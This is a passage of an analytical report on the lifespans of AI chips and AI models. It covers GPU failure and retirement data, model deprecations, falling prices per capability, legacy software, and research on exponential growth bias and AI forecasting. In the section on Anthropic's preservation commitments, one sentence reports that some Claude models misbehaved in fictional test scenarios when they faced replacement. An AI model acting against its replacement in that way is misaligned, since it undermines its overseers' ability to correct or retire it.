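The claim that chips physically wear out in one to three years has much less support. Zeoli traces it to a single 2024 post that quoted the unnamed Google architect. The blogger Goedecke doubts that the architect was quoting real data, because someone who knew how often Google's GPUs fail could have given the rate.

People who believe failure rates are high often cite Meta's paper on Llama 3, an AI model that the company trained on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 interruptions amount to about nine a year per hundred chips, and some commentators have described this as an annual failure rate of 9%.

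However, Meta was counting interruptions to a training job. At this scale the chips work in step, so an error in one can stop all 16,384. Most memory errors don't ruin the chip. Zeoli explains that the chip stops using the faulty row of memory, switches to a spare, and works again after a restart. A chip that has three such errors adds three to the count but may never need replacing.

Even the mistaken reading wouldn't support a life of one to three years. If 9% of chips failed every year, about 75% would still work after three years and 57% after six.

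Counts of replaced chips are much lower. Delta is a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. By Zeoli's account, its operators ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, and replaced six cards in all. He gives annual rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, which correspond to four cards and two. With so few replacements, chance could have changed these rates a lot. The H100s ran for about 243 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for one year), and two replacements in that time would be unsurprising if the true annual rate were anywhere between 0.1% and 3%.

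*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of errors on Delta, adds that no GPU failure brought down the whole system. Of the eight outages it lists, three came from networks, two from file systems, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. The study also describes Delta's H100s as not yet in full operation, so they may have been under less strain than chips in a busy commercial data centre. The records cover 895 days, or about two and a half years, so they would not show a fault that appears only in a chip's fifth year.

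Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran its chips for longer. According to Zeoli, it kept 27,756 Nvidia V100s, the generation before the A100, busy more than 80% of the time for five and a half years. Only 0.4% had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. GPUs can fail in other ways, so this figure doesn't measure how many chips failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use destroys a GPU within three years.

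### Retirements

Cloud companies also publish the dates when they stop renting out old chips. Zeoli finds that they have usually done so seven to nine years after a chip's launch. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, withdrew the V100 in September 2025, eight years after launch. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026. Zeoli counts that as nine years, though the P100 launched in 2016, which makes it about ten. He says none of these chips was withdrawn because it had stopped working.

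Azure had scheduled its own P100 machines for retirement in 2023, according to MBI Deep Dives. The chip therefore left one large cloud about three years before it left another. Wear and the general pace of progress were much the same for both companies, so the retirement date must depend heavily on each company's customers and on what else it could do with the space.

These figures overstate how long a typical chip serves, because cloud companies keep buying a model for years after its launch. A chip bought three years after launch and withdrawn eight years after launch has worked for five years, about the useful life used in the accounts. The date when a model's rentals end also doesn't show how many of the original chips were still running by then.

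Statements by Google and Amazon executives need the same care, because both companies have a reason to make old chips sound valuable. Google has said that TPUs, the AI chips it designs, are running at full capacity after eight years. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. But Nvidia made A100s only from 2020 to 2024, as Goedecke notes, so Amazon's oldest were less than six years old at the time.

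### Why old chips can rise in price while new ones improve

Technical progress pushes down the rent of an old chip only if customers can get the new one.

Suppose a new chip does four times as much work an hour as an old one and rents for $8 an hour. The new chip then does an hour of the old chip's work for $2, so nobody will pay more than $2 an hour for the old chip. If demand grows faster than manufacturers can supply new chips, customers bid the new chip up to $12, and the old chip's rent can rise to $3. Scarcity raises both rents, but the ratio between them stays at four to one because it depends on how much more work the new chip does, which technical progress determines.

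This is roughly what SemiAnalysis describes in early 2026. Demand jumped as people generated more images and video and ran AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computing than a chatbot's reply. Some kinds of memory rose to four or five times their price a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned new projects. Customers who couldn't get Blackwell chips kept their H100s. SemiAnalysis adds that an H100 was still the best value for some training work.

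An owner will keep an old chip running as long as its rent covers its running costs. In the example, if the old chip costs 40 cents an hour to run, progress would have to push the new chip's rent from $12 to below $1.60 before the old one lost money.

A shortage of electricity can make that day come sooner. If a new chip uses twice as much power as an old one, the power that runs two old chips could run one new chip instead. The two old chips together earn $6 an hour, and the new one earns $12. An owner who can buy the new chip at a reasonable price may therefore replace two old ones that are still profitable. Kshirsagar's argument about power is sound here, but it depends on new chips being available, and in 2026 they often weren't.

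Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in the summer of 2026 that demand would exceed capacity through 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. He also said that servers earn back their cost in less than three years and that customers usually commit to AI capacity for at least five. Those commitments protect an owner from falling rents only while the customers can pay. If supply caught up and the new chip's rent fell to $4 an hour, the old one would earn at most $1. Its owner would still have a reason to run it but could no longer expect the income that had justified a high value in the accounts.

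## Support and survival records of software and AI models

Software doesn't wear out. A program from 1990 still works if someone has a machine to run it on, so it falls out of use only when its users give it up or something it depends on disappears. People may keep using a program for years after its supplier ends support. They can't do this if the software runs only on the supplier's machines, and most people use AI models this way. When the supplier switches off such a model, almost everyone loses access to it on the same day.

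### How long AI models stay available

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish the date they withdraw each model from their API, the interface through which other companies' software uses it. The table's dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its November 2026 list of coming shutdowns, and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Each lifetime starts from the date in the model's technical name, which is usually within a few weeks of its release.

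| Model | Date in name | Withdrawn from API | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (second version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
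| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

OpenAI withdrew nine text models on 23 October 2026, not counting previews and specialised versions. The nine had lasted between 18 and 40 months, with a median of 22. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, called the shutdown the end of an era. The 11 models that Anthropic has retired from the Claude 3 family and later generations lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 14. Previews can be withdrawn much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and withdrew it that July.

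Newer models seem to have shorter lives, but a list of retired models exaggerates the trend because it omits recent models that are still in service. The bias is small for Anthropic, which has already retired five of its seven models dated 2025. It will retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027, after nearly 15 months, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 has no retirement date. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are both due to last less than 17 months, well under half the life of the second GPT-4.

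Customers get little time to switch models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would retire the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later.

A single model can also have several retirement dates. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. That was about four months after its release, but developers can use it through the API until April 2027. OpenAI also offers companies and universities some older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its official shutdown by renting dedicated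 machines. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms. Counting only withdrawals from consumer apps therefore overstates how fast AI models become unavailable.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users objected strongly, many under the hashtag #keep4o, so the company restored the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 and did not reverse that decision.

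Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default model. The protest therefore delayed its retirement by about six months. It may also have influenced the replacements. OpenAI (2026) said users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

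*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first protest by GPT-4o users. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described a practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as a business process built around it, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. The practical complaints came from people who had spent months learning what to ask the model and how to use its answers, and GPT-5's better scores didn't make up for that lost work.

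Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37% of those, the model's style and the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. A post could have two reasons. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

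Neither study can show how many users felt this way, because both searched for a protest hashtag, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. According to OpenAI, 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by January 2026. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it includes only those who selected a model that was no longer the default. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users in open revolt days before the final retirement.

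Model retirements also make research hard to repeat. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI plans to withdraw in January 2027. After that, a critic won't be able to rerun the classification through the standard API.

### What Anthropic has promised to preserve

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Storing them is cheap, but keeping a model ready to answer customers ties up expensive chips. Anthropic explained in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, so it has to retire old ones to make room for new ones.

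Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed, but not to act on them. One reason was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. Another was the more speculative possibility that the models have interests of their own.

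In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer thezvi praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he also wanted some form of continued access. Anthropic committed to that only for Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model after its formal retirement, and developers can apply for API access. For most other models, the promise to preserve model weights keeps a later return possible but doesn't help a customer whose software stops working on the retirement date.

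### The falling price of a given capability

An AI model loses its price advantage faster than it leaves service. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, fell about five- to tenfold a year.

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. They took prices from April 2024 to October 2025 from archived copies of a price-comparison website. Their largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

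They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is the date and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a fixed score. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to about 68%.

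The main results cover only frontier models, those for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a test of competition mathematics, the factor was 11.7. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, it was 4.7, but that estimate is based on only 13 prices. Its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with either a rise in price or a very steep fall.

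Earlier estimates of the fall ranged from tenfold to a thousandfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figure to counting the extra tokens, using more models, and leaving out the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have changed unusually fast.

### Competition, hardware and algorithms

A price can fall because sellers accept lower margins, chips get cheaper, or engineers find ways to get the same answer with less computing. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes in two steps.

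To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run, and a fall in its price should reflect technical progress. On the frontier, open-weight prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics test. To remove the effect of hardware, they assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year and divided these factors by 1.43 (1/0.7). That left a factor of just over 3 a year for algorithms.

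Dividing the overall fall by the open-weight fall gives a rough figure for competition, so the whole calculation looks like this:

| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and other differences | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The figure for algorithms is not very sensitive to the assumed rate of hardware improvement. It is still about 3.1 if performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent AI chips. The choice of models matters much more. Across all 72 prices for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, including those off the frontier, the price of a given score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the interval includes no fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. A buyer who always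 picks the best bargain may see costs fall fivefold, while one who picks a typical new model sees a much smaller fall.

Prices also fell unevenly, by about 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the typical cost of running a whole benchmark stayed level or rose, because new models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

Suppose an AI model can do a job for $1 million today. If the price falls fivefold a year, the job will cost $8,000 in three years, and if it falls tenfold, $1,000. An AI chip would still be worth about 30% of its original price by then if chips kept improving at the recent rate. A rule that relies on a dangerous use of AI being too expensive for most people would therefore quickly lose its effect. But eighteen months of prices isn't enough to conclude that the fall will last three years, and a benchmark stops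 being useful for measuring it once most models get nearly everything right.

### Windows 10 after the end of support

Microsoft released Windows 10, an operating system for PCs, in 2015, and ended free support in October 2025. Since then, only owners who have arranged for extended updates have received security fixes.

The usual source for how many people still run Windows 10 is StatCounter, which counts visits to a sample of websites. In November 2025, the month after support ended, 42.7% of active Windows desktops still ran Windows 10 (TechRadar, *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*). The share had dropped to 26.3% by February 2026 (Windows Report, *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026*) but was back at 30.1% in August (DoNews, *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%*).

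Some of that movement is probably noise. The February figure was 9.5 percentage points below January's, and it is unlikely that almost one in ten Windows PCs changed operating system in a month and that some then changed back. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reported a much lower share from another count, 16.9% in July. It also reported that the average Windows 10 device had about three times as many known security flaws as a Windows 11 device. So nine or ten months after support ended, somewhere between a sixth and three-tenths of Windows PCs were still running Windows 10.

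Windows 10's decline resumed in the autumn. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reported a record low in September, with the clearest shift in Germany. Windows 11 took five years to pass 70% of Windows PCs, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026).

### Government systems and the survival of code

Some government software is far older. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed ten critical federal systems, about 8 to 51 years old, that most needed replacing. One, the Department of Education's system for processing student aid applications, dated from 1973 and was written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. When the GAO repeated the exercise in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), it chose 11 systems, eight of which used outdated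 languages. These lists show that systems can remain critical for half a century, but not how old a typical federal system is, because the GAO was looking for the worst cases.

Most individual lines of code have much shorter lives. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, traced lines through the histories of 89 software projects and found that the median line lasted about 2.4 years before a programmer changed or deleted it. The risk of change or deletion was highest for young lines and declined with age. If it had stayed constant, half the remaining lines would have gone every 2.4 years, leaving one in 16 after 9.6 years. Because it declined, more than one in 16 should survive that long.

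Software can change rapidly and still be old, partly because programmers rewrite the parts they are working on, while the parts that have worked for ten years are the least likely to change in the next year. A program can also stay in use after nearly all of its original code has been replaced, so neither the age of a system nor the age of its code is enough to show how obsolete it is.

### Why people keep old software

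Besides paying for the new version, an owner replacing software may have to convert data, retrain staff and buy hardware. Many Windows 10 PCs don't meet the hardware requirements of Windows 11, so their owners have to buy a new computer to get the free upgrade. TechRadar found that consumers often kept an old PC for light tasks and backups, for which a new one would be little better.

Other software may also depend on the old version. In an API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that control how varied a model's answers are. A program that still sends one of them to that version gets an error, so someone has to find and change the code. Researchers who study software interfaces, whose work Wu reviews, recommend that suppliers announce a removal well in advance and tell developers what to use instead. These steps make a move easier to plan, but developers still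 have to do the work. The more programs depend on a system, the more its owner must test before replacing it.

The replacement may also fail. Suppose an old system costs an agency $10 million a year to run, and a new one would cost $50 million to build and $4 million a year to run. If it succeeds, the project pays for itself in a little over eight years. If there is a one-in-four chance that it fails and the agency has to keep the old system, the expected saving drops from $6 million a year to $4.5 million, and at that rate the payback takes about 11 years. Officials have a further reason to wait if they will be blamed for a failed payment system and may have left the job before any savings arrive.

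Suppliers can change this calculation by making old versions more expensive to keep. Companies can buy security updates for Windows 10, but the price rises each year. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributes the renewed switching in the autumn of 2026 mainly to these increases. A supplier that hosts an AI model has more power over its users because it can switch the model off.

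### Writing rules for old and new systems together

A rule that applies only to new products can miss most of the risk for years. Security standards only for PCs sold after October 2025, for example, would not have covered existing Windows 10 machines, which were becoming less secure every month. A rule for those machines would need to address other questions, such as who must supply security updates and for how long.

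The opposite mistake is to write a rule around current products. If a regulator had listed the leading AI models by name in the summer of 2025, most of them would have been removed from OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs by the end of 2026, or be close to removal. The rule would still apply if it also covered their successors.

A regulator that finds a serious fault in a hosted model can order the company hosting it to withdraw it, but no company can withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. Old versions of open-weight models may therefore stay in use for as long as old copies of Windows do. Regulators writing rules for these models have to assume that a version with a known fault will still be running somewhere years later.

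Fast retirement also makes it harder for courts and accident investigators to examine AI models. If a model contributes to a wrongful decision and the case takes two years to reach a judge, the supplier will probably have withdrawn the model by then. Investigators could still test it if the supplier had kept its weights and the settings used for the decision. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, but the promise is voluntary, could change, and doesn't cover other companies' models.

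## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

A legislator drafting rules for AI has to guess how capable the models will be when the rules take effect. If the models improve at a constant percentage rate, the guess will probably be too low. Psychologists and economists call this error exponential growth bias and have found it in students, borrowers and the general public.

Suppose a quantity rises from 1 to 10 in a year. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it multiplies by ten again and reaches 100 after two years. Someone who expects a straight line adds another 9 and predicts 19. After t years, the two forecasts are:

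constant growth = 10^t

straight line = 1 + 9t

On the straight line, the quantity doesn't reach 100 until year 11, nine years late. Tenfold growth a year is realistic for AI, since METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months for AI time horizons works out to about that rate.

The straight line is too high at first, giving 5.5 after six months, while constant growth gives only 3.2. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases over five days in March 2020, early in the pandemic. Participants made both errors, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%.

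### Continuing a series of numbers

The standard experiment dates from 1975, when the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue a growing series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example in which an index stands at 3 in 1971, then at 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148, and people have to estimate its value in 1980. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is 22,026.

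Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a simple model. If the true yearly multiplier is e^b, people continue the series as if it were

αe^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is their general willingness to give large numbers. Both equal 1 for someone who judges growth correctly. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, and α was usually 1 or slightly more.

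In the example b is 1, so a person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 multiplies the figure by e^0.2, or about 1.22, each year. Starting from 148, that gives about 400 for 1980, less than 2% of the correct answer. Someone who added the last increase, 93, every year would have reached 613. For a person who sees the data as a graph, the model predicts an answer of only about 180.

Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found that people extrapolated exponential growth less accurately when they saw more data points. They showed 128 psychology students the same rise, from 3 to 148 in one version, as three, five or seven numbers. With seven numbers, students gave answers about a third as large as with three. They suggest that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller as more numbers fill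 the same interval. If that also holds outside the laboratory, a technology that improves through many small releases will seem to improve more slowly than one that makes the same progress in a few large ones.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed". The follow-ups by Timmers and Wagenaar are a weak defence of it, because Wagenaar also worked on the 1975 study and the task is much the same. Economists have provided better support by finding the bias with questions about money.

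### Savings and debt

In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff measured how common the bias is in the United States. They recruited 569 people from a nationally representative panel and asked, for example, what $100 would be worth after 20 periods at 10% interest per period. Participants had a week to answer, could use any tool and earned more for accurate answers.

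The economists gave each person an accuracy score, a. In their model, a person with score a expects one dollar at interest rate i to grow over T periods to

(1 + ai)^T + (1 − a)iT

If a is 1, this is ordinary compound interest. If a is 0, it is a straight line, because the person ignores interest on earlier interest. The correct answer to the example is $673, while a person with a score of 0 would say $300. The median score was 0.53, which corresponds to about $375.

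A third of participants scored zero, and only 4% were almost exactly right. Neither age nor education made a difference. The low scores are striking because a calculator would have given the correct answer to many of the questions.

The error depends on the growth rate and the period. At 3% a year for five years, compound growth is 15.9% and a straight-line projection gives 15%, so the bias hardly matters. Epoch AI recently estimated that the price-performance of AI chips improves by 49% a year. At that rate, it grows 7.3-fold in five years, while a straight-line projection gives 3.5-fold.

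People's estimates also depend on whether they hear a yearly or a monthly rate. Growth of tenfold a year is about 21% a month. In Levy and Tasoff's model, someone with a score of zero expects 19-fold growth after two years if given the yearly figure, but only about sixfold if given the monthly one. Both are far below the true hundredfold, but the monthly estimate is lower because it also leaves out the compounding within each year.

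Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, linked the bias to real decisions using American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people what a loan would cost to repay in monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. According to Levy and Tasoff, 98% underestimated the rate. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other differences between households.

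This survey question measures the bias only roughly, because a person can get it wrong without misunderstanding compound growth. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year pays an extra $200, which looks like 20% interest. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes less each month. Levy and Tasoff found a similar link between savings and their own, more direct measure of the bias, but neither study shows that the bias caused the low savings.

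People also seem unaware that they misjudge exponential growth. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) gave 96 students questions about growth and banned calculators. A perfect answer to the question chosen for payment earned $25. Beforehand, students said how much they would pay to be given the correct answer. Those who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but the average offer was $5.70. By this measure, 86% were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident.

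That result suggests that the people who most need help won't look for it. But Stango and Zinman found that more biased households used financial advice more, and benefited more from it. Perhaps people take advice because money is complicated in general, without knowing that they misjudge compound growth.

### Changing the question

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele tested whether different wording would reduce the error (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Their 459 participants were students at Swiss universities, none studying science or engineering. All read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases were growing by 26% a day and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. Some then estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long cases would take to reach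 a million.

| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

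Both changes helped, though the numbers used made the problem easier. Thirty days is exactly ten doublings, and many people know that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. The same mistake also produces a smaller error when the question asks about time. Someone who thinks each doubling takes twice as long as it does will answer 60 days instead of 30, but about 31,000 cases instead of a million. But the smaller errors don't explain why so many fewer people erred at all.

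The wording also changed how students judged the value of slowing the disease. Measures such as social distancing would have cut growth to 9% a day and prevented about 986,000 cases within 30 days. The median estimate among students who saw growth rates was 8,600 cases. Students who were asked how much time the measures would gain were much more accurate. The correct answer was about 50 days, and the median answers were 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times. The public might therefore better understand a proposal to slow a technology if officials described how much time it would gain.

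People also predict exponential change better when the series is reversed so that it falls. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after another five years. The median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students predicted correctly. The numbers shown already cover most of the fall, and the answer can't go below zero. People might therefore judge progress in computing better from the falling price of a fixed amount of computing than from the rising amount that a dollar buys.

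Graphs can help if they have the right scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people forecasting from epidemic graphs made large underestimates on an ordinary scale and much smaller ones on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. But when Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a graph of how $100 would grow, it had no effect on the bias.

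Helping people with the arithmetic has had mixed results. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Lammers and colleagues reduced the error by taking people through the calculation in stages, which also increased support for social distancing. In Wagenaar's experiments, forecasting one year at a time made no difference, because people used the same low multiplier at every step. The results probably differ because Lammers and colleagues told people the doubling time, while Wagenaar's participants had to work out the growth rate themselves. Schonger and Sele's students still made large errors even when they knew about the bias.

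Regulators can also require lenders to tell borrowers the answer. Before the US government enforced the disclosure of annual interest rates, more biased borrowers paid higher rates on their loans than less biased ones. Stango and Zinman found in a later study that this gap narrowed after enforcement began. Such disclosure is possible because lenders know the interest rate on a loan, but nobody knows next year's growth rate for AI.

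### From the laboratory to technology

None of these experiments asked people to forecast computing or AI, so applying their results to technology is an inference. It is more reasonable for voters and legislators than for specialists. Most participants were students or members of the public, and Timmers and Wagenaar gave theirs 30 seconds a problem and told them not to use formal mathematics. A specialist can take a week and plot the trend on a logarithmic scale.

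Tools don't guarantee a good answer, though. Levy and Tasoff's survey participants were free to use them, and a spreadsheet made no significant difference to students' scores in the laboratory experiment. Specialists may share some of the bias, but comparing their AI forecasts with what happened is the better test.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. Benchmark scores and chip prices are also noisy, which gives some reason to expect people to make the same error when judging technological growth.

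A bigger difficulty is that the experimenters fixed the growth rate. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Someone who gives a low answer because booms usually end is wrong in the experiment, though the same reasoning may well be right outside it. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all processes that people describe as exponential eventually meet limits. A logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, may describe them better in the long run.

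Suppose the quantity in the first example, which rose from 1 to 10 in a year, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20. The ratio of the quantity to the room left below the ceiling then multiplies by the same factor each year. It goes from 1/19 to 10/10 in the first year, a factor of 19, and to 19/1 in the second. After two years the quantity is therefore 19, as the straight line predicted, and the forecast of 100 is more than five times too high. The forecaster can't tell from two observations which curve is right.

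Even several observations may not show whether growth is exponential. Wagenaar and Timmers calculated that the simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches 2,625 four steps later, while exponential growth, which also matches those five numbers, reaches about 8,100.

Assuming a constant rate of change can also mislead. If an official in 2004 had expected the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers to keep falling as fast as it had since 1995, they would have predicted a 2014 price below 1% of the 2004 level. Byrne and colleagues estimate that it was about 28%.

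## AI forecasts scored against what happened

If specialists share the exponential growth bias that experiments have found in students, their forecasts of AI should be too low. Three groups made forecasts detailed enough to check, looking about three years, one year, and eight months ahead. They mostly underestimated AI, though not on every measure, and some overestimated other technologies.

### Forecasts from 2022

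From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Others were experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

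By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
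| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a low forecast for something that happened isn't necessarily a mistake. But all four of these events happened. If they were independent, the chance of that was 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, by the superforecasters' estimates, and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

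But the four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on how fast AI models improved. In the extreme case, the progress that led to the Olympiad gold would also have guaranteed the other three, and the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, 2.3% or 8.6%. The true figure lies between this and the figure that assumes independence. Forecasters were badly surprised, but the results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

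On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did, which made the experts less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore reflect enthusiasm for their own field as much as insight.

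Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or assuming that the past rate of change would continue (trend extrapolation). The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

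The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Trend extrapolation may do less well on AI, where the rate of progress has changed.

### Forecasts for 2025

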